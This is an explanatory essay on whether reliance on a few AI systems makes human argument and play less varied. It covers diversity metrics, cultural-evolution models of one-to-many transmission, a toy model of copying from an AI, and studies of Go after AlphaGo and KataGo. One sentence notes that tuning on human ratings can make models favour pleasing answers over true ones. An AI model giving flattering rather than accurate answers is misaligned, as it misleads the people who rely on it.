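# Does learning from a few AI models make human reasoning and argument more alike?

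## What it means for thinking to become more alike, and how it is measured

Millions of people now learn, write and argue with the help of a few AI models. Two students who have never met may ask the same model for the best case against a tax and come away with the same points, and two Go professionals may prepare for a match with the same program. The worry is that reasoning and argument will grow more alike across many such people. This is usually called homogenisation, which means a fall in the variety of moves, ideas or arguments across a population. It can happen even if each person's own ideas become better or more varied, because it is a property of the group rather than of any one person or essay.

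Thinking leaves no record, so researchers study what people play and write. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) treats language, perspective and reasoning as separate ways in which people can become more alike. The distinction matters because people can come to write in the same style and still disagree, or make the same argument in their own words.

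The evidence concerns two kinds of AI, game engines and language models. An engine is a program that plays a board game and scores positions, such as KataGo for Go or Stockfish for chess. The best engines are far stronger than any human. To learn from one, a player enters a position, looks at the estimated chance of winning after each candidate move, and compares the engine's top-rated move with their own choice. The engine gives no reasons, and Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The dual edges of AI* that the player has to work out why the move is good. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train this way every day, and much of the training consists of replicating the program's moves. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text in reply to text. Developers train it to predict the next token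 (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing, then tune it with sample instructions and human preferences. People ask it for drafts, explanations, solutions, or objections to something they believe. When they argue against it in order to improve, much as a Go player practises against an engine, it serves as an AI sparring partner. This may have different effects from having it write an essay for them.

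### Quality, skill and well-founded agreement

A fall in variety does not by itself show whether quality has risen or fallen. A hundred chess beginners who each play a different bad opening are varied, but they all open badly. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) measured quality and variety of structure separately in essays that students wrote with AI. It found better essays along with less variety, and did not assume that the loss of variety was bad.

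Loss of skill is also different from thinking becoming more alike. People lose skill when they do worse unaided than they used to, and a researcher can observe this in one person by taking the tool away. People can become more alike without losing skill. For example, a generation of board-game players could all settle on the same opening while each of them got stronger.

Agreement that rests on good evidence is harder to separate from agreement that comes from copying, because diversity scores measure only what share of people do what. Suppose every doctor in a country switches to the better of two drugs after reading the trials. Prescriptions become less varied, which is homogenisation by the definition above, although it is also progress. The score would fall by the same amount if every doctor had copied one careless textbook. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about how people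 reached the view, and the most useful kind is agreement between parties who could not have copied each other.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that the main families of human openings survived the arrival of later Go programs, which learned entirely by playing against themselves, with no human games to imitate. Beheim takes this as a sign that the programs had rediscovered what human players already knew. The inference is somewhat indirect because it relies on what humans went on playing. Chess offers more direct evidence, since the self-taught program AlphaZero arrived at the first moves that humans prefer, in roughly the same proportions.

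### From shares to an effective number

The first step in measuring how alike people's thinking is is to sort their choices into variants, the alternative moves, ideas or arguments that a person can adopt from others. The share of all choices that fall on variant i is p_i, and the shares add up to one.

In a hypothetical group of 100 players, each player uses one opening a year. In year one, they spread evenly over ten openings. In year two, 82 of them play the same opening, which nobody had played before, and the other 18 each play a different new opening. Whether variety rose or fell depends on the measure.

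| Measure | Formula | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | number of variants present | 10 | 19 |
| Top-four share | sum of the four largest p_i | 40% | 85% |
| Herfindahl index | Σ p_i² | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ p_i ln p_i | 2.30 | 0.99 |
| Effective number, order one | exp(Shannon entropy) | 10 | 2.7 |
| Effective number, order two | 1 / Herfindahl index | 10 | 1.5 |

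Richness went up because it counts an opening tried by one player the same as the opening that 82 people play. It ignores balance, or how evenly players are spread across openings. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, gives the example of the great apes. There are eight species, but 99.99% of individual apes are human, so for most purposes there is effectively one species.

The top-four share adds up the shares of the four most common variants. It measures concentration, the degree to which a few variants account for most of what people do, and comes from economics, where it shows how far a few firms dominate a market. Choi and colleagues applied it to standard patterns (*joseki*), corner sequences in Go that leave both players about even, and found that it rose steeply once engines became available. Its weakness is that it ignores how the total is divided among the four. The total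 is 40% if four patterns have 10% each, and also if one has 37% and the other three have 1% each.

The Herfindahl index squares each opening's share of players and adds the results, so the most popular openings count most. It equals the chance that two players picked at random, with repeat picks allowed, used the same opening. That chance is one in ten in year one and about two in three in year two. Rare variants add very little to the index, and the 18 experimenters contribute only 0.0018 of the year-two total of 0.6742.

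Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an observer should be about the opening of a player picked at random. It gives rare variants more weight, but its scale is logarithmic and hard to read. Halving the number of equally common openings lowers the entropy by 0.69, whether the number falls from 200 to 100 or from two to one. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measure the variety of factual claims in AI-written text. They reject raw entropy because of its logarithmic scale and use its exponential instead.

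The exponential is an effective number: the number of equally common variants that would give the same diversity score as the unequal mix observed. The ecologist Mark Hill put a whole family of these into one formula in 1973:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q sets how much weight common variants get. The formula gives richness at q = 0 and one over the Herfindahl index at q = 2. It is undefined at q = 1, where its exponent has a zero denominator, but it approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. As q goes to infinity, it approaches one over the largest share.

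The formula is easier to understand in terms of rarity, which is one divided by an opening's share. In year two, 82 players share an opening with rarity 1.22, and 18 have openings with rarity 100. As Leinster explains, each Hill number is an average of these rarities over the population, and the orders differ only in the kind of average. The ordinary mean is 19, which is the richness. The geometric mean is 2.7. The harmonic mean, in which small values dominate, is 1.5.

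Effective numbers also match what most people would want "twice as varied" to mean. If two equally large groups have the same spread of shares but no openings in common, the combined group has twice the effective number of either one.

Different orders can rank the same data differently, so a researcher can choose the one that supports the conclusion they want. To prevent this, Leinster plots D_q for every order. In the example, year one is a flat line at 10. Year two starts at 19, drops below year one at an order of about 0.36, and ends near 1.2. Such crossings are common in real data. For marine life at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, the curves cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, so which of the two is more diverse depends on the order.

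Whether to use order one or order two depends on how much rare alternatives matter. If the 18 experimenters all moved to one shared opening, the order-two number would barely change, from 1.48 to 1.42, while the order-one number would drop from 2.7 to 1.6. Order two is the better guide to how often people run into the same thing, and order one is better for measuring the range of alternatives a population still uses.

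Every measure in the table depends on what counts as one variant. Beheim uses the first two moves of a Go game, which have 16,902 possibilities after allowing for the board's symmetry. Players have used 256 of them, eight cover 90% of games, and the order-one effective number is 11.1. Choi and colleagues use the first eight moves in a corner, and their Herfindahl index before the engines, around 0.005, corresponds to about 200 equally common patterns. Both the 11.1 and the 200 describe professional Go, but they can't be meaningfully compared.

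The formula also counts any two variants as completely different, so two openings that differ by a trivial detail count as being just as different as two opposed plans. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) identifies this as a shortcoming of Hill numbers and develops scores that account for similarity between variants.

Larger samples tend to turn up more variants, so a survey that finds 18 among 100 people may not reflect more variety than one that finds 10 among 50. Beheim deals with this by repeatedly drawing 100 games from each period and averaging the results. Wright and colleagues argue that even equal samples mislead, because a sample of fixed size misses more of the rare items in a varied source and so understates its variety more. They use the number of claims that appear only once or twice to estimate how much of each source the sample covers, then cut every sample down to the same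 coverage.

### Novelty and turnover

Novelty is how far a move or idea departs from the existing record. It can be high even as variety, which compares people with each other, falls. In year two of the example, every opening is new, yet the effective number has fallen from 10 to below 3.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measures novelty in Go by finding the first move that makes a game's sequence unlike any earlier game in the data, and subtracting that move's number from 60. A game whose first new move is move 10 scores 50. The paper measures quality separately, using the Go program KataGo to compare the win rate after the human's move with the win rate after the program's preferred move. Separate measures are needed because, in professional Go, novelty and quality rose in the same years that Choi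 and colleagues found the variety of corner patterns falling.

The novelty score depends on the record of past games as well as on players' habits. That record grows every year, which pushes new moves later in the game even if habits stay the same. An opening also counts as new only the first time it is played, so of the 82 players who share one in year two, 81 would be following a line already on record.

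Jensen–Shannon divergence measures turnover, the amount by which the mix of variants has changed between two years. Let the shares be p_i in the first year and r_i in the second, and let m_i be their average. Then

JSD = ½ Σ p_i ln(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ r_i ln(r_i/m_i)

The divergence is zero if the two years are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, if they have no variant in common. The example reaches the maximum, as would a second year in which the players spread evenly over fifty new openings. Divergence shows that something changed but not whether variety went up or down, so Beheim plots it next to the effective number.

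### Individual breadth and variety across people

Suppose 100 people each know two arguments about some question, and no two people share an argument, so the group knows 200 in total. Then they all learn the same ten arguments from one source, and these replace the ones they had. Each person now knows five times as many arguments as before, but the group's total has fallen from 200 to ten.

This gives small groups more arguments. Any two people used to have four between them and now have ten. A group of five has as many as before, and a group of six or more has fewer. Someone who judges by their own knowledge, or by a conversation with a friend, would notice only the improvement.

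Ecologists conventionally separate these levels by calling the variety within a typical site alpha, the variety of all the sites pooled together gamma, and gamma divided by alpha beta, which is the effective number of distinct sites. If each person is treated as a site, the example begins with an alpha of 2 and a beta of 100, for a gamma of 200, and ends with an alpha of 10 and a beta of 1, for a gamma of 10. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) gives a reason to prefer the order-one Hill number for this purpose: it is the only Hill number that meets the usual requirements and also splits into independent within-group and between-group parts.

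Before language models, *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* found that recommender systems, which suggest products to shoppers, can make each person's purchases more diverse while making total sales less diverse. The systems lead people to products that are new to them, but often lead different people to the same products. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI help with writing, where more ideas for each writer need not mean more ideas among writers. An experiment that scores each participant's work separately therefore cannot detect homogenisation, because detecting it requires comparing participants with one another.

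### Measuring arguments in prose

Arguments are harder to sort into variants than moves on a board. A wide vocabulary doesn't show that arguments vary, because, as *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) notes, many different words can carry essentially one meaning. Wright and colleagues use a language model to split each text into single claims and a second program to group claims that imply each other. They then compute the order-one effective number from each group's share of the claims. This measures variety in what is said, which is close to what a question about argument needs, but its accuracy depends on the grouping. In their checks, about 14% of claims that belonged in a group had been left out of it. Such errors make a text look more varied than it is.

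Another method takes less work because it doesn't require sorting the texts. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. If the average cosine over all pairs of texts goes up, the texts have presumably grown more alike.

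In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cosine similarity above 0.8 is good evidence of convergence, as an earlier study of language models had treated it. That threshold is far above the median for answers to unrelated prompts, which was about 0.11. But answers that gave *different* ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs passed 0.8. Much of the apparent convergence therefore came from sharing a topic, a length and a tone, but not all of it, because the earlier study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

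Vectors can also overstate variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of independent directions in which the pooled answers varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change they could not distinguish from chance, although more of the answers could not be classified. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) acknowledges that its own vector-based results may instead miss variety a human reader would notice. Of the alternatives described in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), the one most relevant to argument uses language-inference models to compare the propositions or opinions that texts convey, leaving aside their grammar and general subject.

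Showing homogenisation with any of these measures requires a comparison, either with the same people before the AI arrived or with similar people who don't use it. In the metaphor data, 80.5% of 750 AI answers compared time to a river. But the river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time, and the earlier study collected no human answers, so the figure can't show whether the models' answers were less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowd workers, but dropped them from the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

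## How copying from few sources reduces variety

When two people learn from the same teacher, they become more alike, even if they never meet. Cultural evolution theory models this effect across a whole population, using tools from population genetics. It treats ideas somewhat like genes. People adopt variants of ideas from one another and occasionally invent new ones, and over time some variants spread while others die out. The theory's main models are decades older than ChatGPT, so they weren't developed to make a point about AI.

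### Parents, peers and teachers

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman (1981), in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, sort learning by who teaches whom. In vertical transmission people learn from their parents, in horizontal transmission from their own generation, and in oblique transmission from older people who are not their parents, such as teachers. The route affects how fast a culture changes and how much variety it holds. In an interview with Kubota (2017), Feldman said that culture changes very slowly when people learn from their parents, and gave religious attitudes and political preferences as examples. He said people learn tastes in entertainment, food and clothing from their peers.

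Variety can fall even when nobody prefers one teacher to another. *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation* (Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman, 2011) models a group of constant size. At each step a newcomer copies a randomly chosen member, and then another member dies. By chance, some members die before anyone copies them, and their variants may die with them. Without new inventions, one variant eventually takes over. In a group of 25, a variant that starts with one person has a one-in-25 chance of taking over, which takes 24 generations on average when it happens. In a group of 125, it takes 124 generations. Chance therefore removes variety slowly in a large population, and even a low innovation rate (the share of learners in each round who adopt something new instead of copying) can make up the losses.

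One-to-many transmission, in which a single source teaches a large part of the population, removes this protection. In Aoki and colleagues' model, every newcomer copies one teacher until that teacher dies, and a randomly chosen survivor then becomes the teacher. A variant that only the teacher holds has a 52% chance of taking over a group of 25, in about four generations. A variant that someone else invents has a 2% chance, half of what it would have under random copying. A larger group barely helps, because the teacher's variant still takes over about half the time among 125 people, in about six generations.

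Geneticists summarise such results with the effective population size, the size of a randomly copying group that would lose variety equally fast. It counts people, so it differs from the effective number of variants. With a single teacher, it is about 2.26, whatever the real size of the group. A million people who all copy one teacher therefore lose variety about as fast as two or three people who copy each other at random.

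Aoki and colleagues also found that one-to-many transmission doesn't speed up cultural change in the long run, which earlier writers had not expected. The teacher's inventions are more likely to spread than they would be under random copying, and everyone else's are less likely to. These effects cancel out if all members are equally inventive. Even a teacher who invents twice as often as the others raises the long-run rate of change by only about half. So a population with one teacher can be very uniform at any given moment and still replace its ideas as fast as one that copies at random.

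The paper describes its assumptions as extreme and its numbers as useful only for comparing one way of learning with another. Real groups rarely have one teacher, although the archaeologist Nicole Pigeot suggested that a single specialist may have taught everyone at Etiolles, a prehistoric site in France, to make stone tools. People in small societies usually learn from many others. *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers* (Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses observations of Aka children in the Central African Republic. In middle childhood, about 14% of learning came from parents, 28% from siblings and other close relatives of the same generation, 28% from unrelated children and 21% from unrelated adults. Each category contains several people, so an Aka child has many sources, and no two children have quite the same ones.

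### Whom and what people prefer to copy

People rarely copy at random. A transmission bias is any tendency to copy some variants or teachers more often than random copying would. *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (Boyd and Richerson, 1985) sets out the main kinds, and *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2023) illustrates them with table-tennis grips. A beginner who tries several grips and keeps the one that works best shows content bias, which Boyd and Richerson call direct bias. A beginner who copies the grip of whoever scores the most points shows success bias. Beginners can also go by how many players use each grip. If 60% of players use one grip, random copying would lead 60% of beginners to adopt it. Beginners have a conformist bias if 80% adopt it and an anti-conformist bias if only 40% do.

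| Bias | What the learner observes | What the learner copies | Usual effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The variant itself | The variant that works or appeals most | Falls if people judge alike |
| Success | How well each person does | Whatever the best performer does | Falls, especially if everyone agrees who is best |
| Prestige | Whom others admire or copy | Whatever that person does | Falls, sometimes towards a variant with no special merit |
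| Conformist | How common each variant is | The commonest variant | Falls within a group, though groups may differ |
| Anti-conformist | How common each variant is | A less common variant | Rises |

Success and prestige biases can spread useless habits along with useful ones, because the learner copies a person without knowing which habits made that person successful. Prestige also carries over from one activity to another, as when villagers copy a great fisherman's way of growing yams.

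Egozi and Ram isolate one part of prestige, the tendency to copy people whom others have already copied. They show that under simple assumptions it works like drawing coloured balls from an urn and returning each ball along with a new one of the same colour. A colour that happens to be drawn early becomes more likely to be drawn again. Before the first draw, no colour has an advantage beyond its starting share, but the final mix can be very lopsided. In their model, copying people who are successful acts like natural selection, while copying people who are already popular acts like chance in a small population. A teacher can therefore become dominant partly because the first learners happened to choose them.

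The effect of conformity depends on whether adopting one variant means rejecting the others. When people must choose between two variants, Aoki and colleagues find that conformity suppresses novelty almost completely. They model a group of 25 in which each newcomer observes four people and nearly always follows the majority. Even if every member invents something once a generation, the group produces an invention that spreads to everyone only about once in 300,000 generations.

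In a second model, people can hold many traits at once, as someone can know many arguments. Conformity leaves fewer traits in the group, as expected, but it also leaves any two people with less in common. A new trait is rare and conformists seldom copy rare traits, so it tends to stay with the few people who have it. When people strongly prefer new traits, each person and the group as a whole hold more traits, and any two people have much more in common. In a group of 100 with fairly accurate copying, a trait held by one person has about a 9% chance of being held by another given person if copying is random. With the strong preference for new traits, that chance approaches 90% as the group grows.

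Hewlett and colleagues list low variation within groups as a property of conformity. This fits cases where a person holds one trait or another better than cases where a person can hold many at once. Both cases matter for arguments, because a person may know ten arguments about a tax but put only one in an essay. Of the ways of learning that Aoki and colleagues compare, only learning from a single teacher leaves the group with few traits and also produces a large overlap between the traits its members hold.

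### What changes when the teacher is an AI

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) apply this theory to AI. They define machine culture as culture that machines generate or pass on. They argue that AI now acts on all three things a culture needs to evolve: variation (people hold different variants), transmission (variants pass from one person to another) and selection (people adopt some variants more than others).

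Self-taught programs and language models can both add variety. The main example is AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, far more than a person could play in a lifetime, and could find moves that human players, following tradition, had never tried. Language models mostly reproduce what people have written, but they can combine ideas from communities that seldom read each other.

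A language model stores knowledge as a book does and can also explain it as a teacher does, so less knowledge is lost to faulty memory. This may protect rare ideas as well as common ones, and Brinkmann and colleagues mention efforts to use such models to revive dying languages. They also point out that models perform poorly with languages and communities that left little training text. When a model edits writing from such a community, it may make that writing less distinctive.

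Recommender systems choose which people and products users see, and users in turn choose which AI systems to use. Developers also tune models with human ratings, which can favour pleasing answers over true ones.

Brinkmann and colleagues call their list of effects tentative conjectures, and their framework does not predict whether variety will rise or fall. They worry about having only a few monolithic models, but also about a "Tower of Babel" in which personalised models confirm what each user already thinks and people lose a shared view of the world. An AI might also make more arguments available while steering most people to the same few. The outcome depends on how many people copy the AI, how varied its answers are and what people do with them.

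The biases in the table give some reason to expect a lot of copying. A strong engine invites success bias because its results against humans are public, and players need not argue about which master to follow. A language model may have an equally public record in programming or mathematics, but that record is weak evidence of whether its argument against a tax is good. Someone who trusts it on the tax because it is good at mathematics is doing what the villagers did with the fisherman and the yams. As more people use a model, its popularity also becomes a stronger reason for others to use it.

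Availability also affects whom people learn from, although it isn't strictly a bias. Hunter-gatherer children learn mostly from their parents while they stay close to them, and more from other children once they spend their days in play groups. People can consult an AI at any age and any hour, and one model can answer a million people in the same evening, far more than a human tutor could teach. Textbooks and broadcasters also reach millions, but they can't answer an individual reader's question, so readers must still work out some of the answer themselves or ask someone else. If the model gives all its users much the same reply, this is one-to-many transmission on a very large scale.

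Asking an AI also removes information that other biases rely on. A learner who watches ten players can see that seven of them use the same opening, but one who reads a single AI answer can't see how many others hold it, and so can neither conform nor deliberately differ. Losing anti-conformity matters more for variety, because it is the only bias in the table that increases it. A student who wants an unusual argument may pick one that thousands of other students received the same week. Conformity can still return through the model, since Brinkmann and colleagues note that such systems can favour whatever is prevalent in their training data.

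An AI teacher also weakens the link between what people learn and where they live. Parents, neighbours and local teachers pass on different things in different places, so communities stay distinct even when the people within each one are fairly alike. A model that serves every community reduces the differences between them, and a researcher who studied only one town would miss this loss. Hewlett and colleagues quote a related prediction from Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman that a society in which elders matter as well as parents will change less and have less variation within it. They count strong oral traditions as part of the elders' influence. A language model trained on years of existing text is somewhat like such a tradition, although developers can replace it much faster.

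### An illustration: one AI and many people

A simple model shows how these factors combine. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of AI's current effects.

In a very large population, everyone holds one argument about some question and reconsiders it once a round. A share u of people innovates, each with an argument that nobody has used before. Of the rest, a share a copies an AI that always gives the same argument, and the others each copy a random person from the previous round. If x is the share of people who hold the AI's argument, its share in the next round is

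x_next = (1 − u)[a + (1 − a)x]

The first term in the square brackets stands for people who copy the AI, and the second for people who copy someone who already holds its argument. In the long run x stops changing. Setting x_next equal to x gives

x = (1 − u)a / (1 − (1 − u)(1 − a))

If a is 0.10 and u is 0.05, x is about 66%. Although one person in ten consults the AI, about two in three end up with its argument. The argument's share starts at zero and reaches 9.5% after one round, 36% after five and 52% after ten.

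Most of these people never asked the AI. In any late round, 9.5% of the population has just copied the AI, while 56% has picked up the same argument from another person. In the model, a study that compared AI users with non-users would make the AI look much less influential than it is, because the non-users have already absorbed most of the effect. Comparing people's arguments with a record from before the AI arrived would avoid this problem.

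The AI's share, x, also gives the effective number of arguments. The 66% of people in that share hold the same argument, while the rest hold so many different ones that they almost never match. Two random people therefore match with a probability of about x², or 0.43. The order-two effective number is one divided by this probability, about 2.3. Without the AI, 1,000 people with the same innovation rate would have an effective number of about 100.

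The order-two number gives little weight to the third of the population that disagrees with the AI. If those people were spread evenly over 100 other arguments, the order-one number would be about 9. Many alternatives would survive, but a person would seldom encounter any particular one.

If the AI instead spreads its answers evenly over m arguments, two people who each hold one of its arguments have a 1 in m chance of holding the same one. The overall chance of a match drops to x²/m, and the effective number of arguments rises in proportion to m.

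| Share copying the AI (a) | Innovation rate (u) | People holding an AI argument (x) | Effective number, m = 1 | Effective number, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 16% | 39 | 392 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 66% | 2.3 | 23 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 29% | 12 | 123 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 90% | 1.2 | 12 |

When one person in ten copies the AI, raising the innovation rate from 5% to 20% increases variety about as much as having the AI draw on five arguments instead of one. But more innovation cuts the share of people who hold an AI argument to 29%, while more varied AI answers leave it at 66%.

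Variety depends on how evenly the AI uses its arguments as well as how many it knows. An AI that knows ten arguments but gives the same one four times out of five has an effective number of arguments of about 1.6, and the population's effective number ends up at 3.6 instead of 23.

If people divide themselves equally among three AI models that all give the same argument, m is still 1 and the effective number doesn't change. If the three models gave different arguments, the effective number would rise to 7. The number of companies or products is therefore a poor measure of variety unless we also measure how much their answers differ.

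### Where the assumptions matter

People in the model adopt whatever argument they meet, but real people are choosier. If half of those who consult the AI reject its argument and copy a random person instead, the argument's long-run share falls only from 66% to 49%, because many of the people they copy already hold it. If they think of their own arguments instead, the share falls much further, to 33%.

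People also change what they copy. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews experiments in which one person reads a text and recalls it, the next person reads the recalled version, and so on. In the earliest, published by Frederic Bartlett in 1932, English participants passed on Native American folk tales. The stories became shorter and lost detail, and supernatural events that made no sense to the participants disappeared or turned into familiar ones. In later experiments, material drifted towards gender stereotypes and other things people already believed.

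People who share the same expectations tend to distort a text in the same direction as they pass it on, so two different arguments can turn into one familiar argument, though such changes may sometimes protect variety. Mesoudi and Whiten's review suggests that the gist is what survives. If so, an AI's main point could spread widely while its wording and examples vary, and a comparison of vocabulary would miss this. Imprecise copying alone also does little to protect variety. In the single-teacher model of Aoki and colleagues, people still have a substantial amount in common when a learner picks up a given trait from the teacher only half the time.

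The AI in the illustration never changes its argument, but developers update real models often. If the AI switches to a new argument once, some people keep copying the old one from each other. The effective number rises to about 4.7 after four or five rounds, when the two arguments are equally common, then falls back to 2.3 as the new one takes over. If the AI gave a new argument every round, the effective number would settle at about 30. Frequent updates preserve variety only if the new version argues differently from the old one, and they preserve less if people drop old arguments quickly. A model may also learn from what its users write, which makes the AI part of the population it influences.

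The illustration also leaves out conformity, which would make the outcome depend on how common the AI's argument already is. Suppose people who don't ask the AI adopt its argument only if at least two of three randomly chosen people hold it. If nobody holds the argument at first, its share levels off at about 14%, because most groups of three include at most one person who holds it. If something raises the share above about 42%, it climbs to 94% under the same rule. An established human consensus could therefore last a long time despite the AI's influence and then break down quickly. Where people start with no consensus, conformity is more likely to spread the AI's argument, because it may be the only one that many people share.

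Finally, nobody in the illustration gains by being different. If the people who copy others took up the AI's argument a third less often than its share of the population, as anti-conformists might, it would level off at 22% and the effective number would be about 20. To do this, people need a reason to differ and need to know which arguments are common. A student who hands in the standard case against a tax may get full marks for it, and rarely sees what the rest of the class wrote. Professional Go and chess players have both, because opponents can prepare for popular openings and game records show which ones those are.

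## What Go engines did to professional play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Stones stay in place unless the opponent captures them. Games usually start in the corners, where territory is easiest to enclose, and over the centuries players have worked out hundreds of standard patterns for these openings. Game records go back to the 1600s, so researchers can compare how people played before and after programs overtook them.

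### From AlphaGo to daily practice

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It then played top professionals online under the names Magister and Master. Gu Li, who lost to it, asked what players should do on finding that their "previous awareness, cognition and choices are all wrong" (Fortune, 2017). In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The self-taught AlphaGo Zero followed in October. Beheim gives its rating as 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. Taken literally, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

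DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so professionals could study its published games but couldn't use it to analyze their own positions. According to Choi and colleagues, they could first do this with an AI in February 2017, when the program Leela became public. Leela's early versions were only about as strong as the best European players, but clearly superhuman public engines followed from late 2017. David Wu described his engine KataGo in a 2019 paper. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told the games blogger Lantz that players took to KataGo because it was immediately more useful for study. Earlier engines gave only a chance of winning, but KataGo also estimates the score in points, which is how people judge a game.

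Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, starts his mornings with KataGo. He follows the blue spot that marks the engine's top-rated move and rearranges stones to work out the reason for it, according to the website Live in the Future, which draws on a feature in MIT Technology Review. Shin calls this "almost like an ascetic practice" and says KataGo became much stronger around 2020, about when he rose to number one.

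Morse studies by testing his own ideas. He guesses that a variation will score half a point better, tries it, finds that KataGo scores it three points worse, and revises his theory. This probably preserves more variety than following the engine's top suggestion, because the player comes up with the alternatives. But with both methods, players rely on KataGo's scores to decide which moves to keep.

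According to Live in the Future, 37.5% of Shin Jin-seo's moves match the engine's choice, against an average of 28.5% for professionals. Judging how much of this is copying requires a baseline from before the engines. Shin and colleagues compared professional moves since 1950 with KataGo's choices and found that about 40% matched. People had played most of those moves before any strong engine existed, so strong players often agree with an engine they have never seen. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Shin and colleagues counted only the first 60 moves of each game.

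### Better moves, and new ones sooner

Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. To judge the quality of the moves, they had the Go engine KataGo generate 10,000 continuations for each, or 58 billion in all. A move scores 100 if it matches the engine's choice, and one point less for each percentage point of winning chance it gives up. They then estimated how the score changed from year to year while holding the player constant, so that changes in who was playing could not produce the trend.

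The quality of moves barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–2017. The first new move of a game also began to come earlier, even though the growing record of past games pushes it later. ZME Science reports that the share of games showing novel strategies rose from 63% in 2015 to 88% in 2018. Those figures must use a stricter definition of novelty than the first new move, because by move 21, 99% of games contain a sequence nobody has played before.

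The new moves also got better. Before the engines, a game's first new move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which left new moves only about 0.09 points behind.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised the engine's recommendations. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still showed improvement. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although by then almost every game is in a position no one has seen before. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's choice. New moves that differed from KataGo's choice also came earlier in the game.

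The researchers also had an engine play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the record, as if they dated from just before 2016, so that human moves repeating these games would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed. However, the test could still count moves learned from an engine as new. At 60 moves a game, it adds only about 10,000 games, and professionals who prepare with an engine choose which positions to explore, including some that those games may never reach.

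In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive player tuesdaybornwhale raises the more basic objection that nobody memorises whole boards in Go. Players memorise local patterns, which hardly affect one another early in the game. One of the blogger's practice games differed from every game in a large database by move 7, but at move 36 both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Removing the engine's first choice doesn't remove memorised moves either, because early positions usually offer more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and strong players know most of them.

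This objection holds against the tests. They make it unlikely that players recite whole games, but they can't rule out players combining memorised corner patterns. This matters for variety because people who memorise patterns from one engine will tend to memorise the same ones.

Tuesdaybornwhale goes further and argues that professionals have not really improved. A 2021 paper from the same research group found better moves only up to about move 60, and the blogger thinks the later moves decide games. But improvement late in a game is hard to detect with the quality score, because one side is often far ahead by then and even a poor move barely lowers the chance of winning. This problem, which Tuesdaybornwhale raises in an appendix, weakens the case for stagnation as well as the case for progress.

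Averages also can't show whether players became more alike. In a popular essay, Karlsson at first thought the graph of move quality showed that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest of the past. Karlsson later corrected this, because the band around the line showed uncertainty about the average, not the spread of players.

### Fewer patterns in the corners

To measure the local patterns directly, Choi and colleagues collected nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. In each game, they found the first corner where the players fought and recorded the first eight alternating moves there. They ignored later corners because stones already on the board influence play there. About 52,500 games had usable patterns.

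For about 15 years before the engines, the four most common patterns made up between 8% and 13% of the total. After Leela's release, their share rose to 37%. The Herfindahl index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, so the order-two effective number of patterns fell from about 200 to about 20. The five most popular earlier patterns quickly went out of use. The new most popular pattern had been almost unknown before 2017 and soon reached a share of 18.7%. By the engine's estimate, the new patterns also left the two sides closer to even, which is the purpose of a standard pattern.

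The order-two number is sensitive to a single popular sequence. If the new favourite peaked when the index did, it contributed 0.187², or about 0.035 of the 0.05. Leaving it out and rescaling the rest gives an effective number of about 44, which is more than 20 but still far below 200, so the narrowing went well beyond one sequence.

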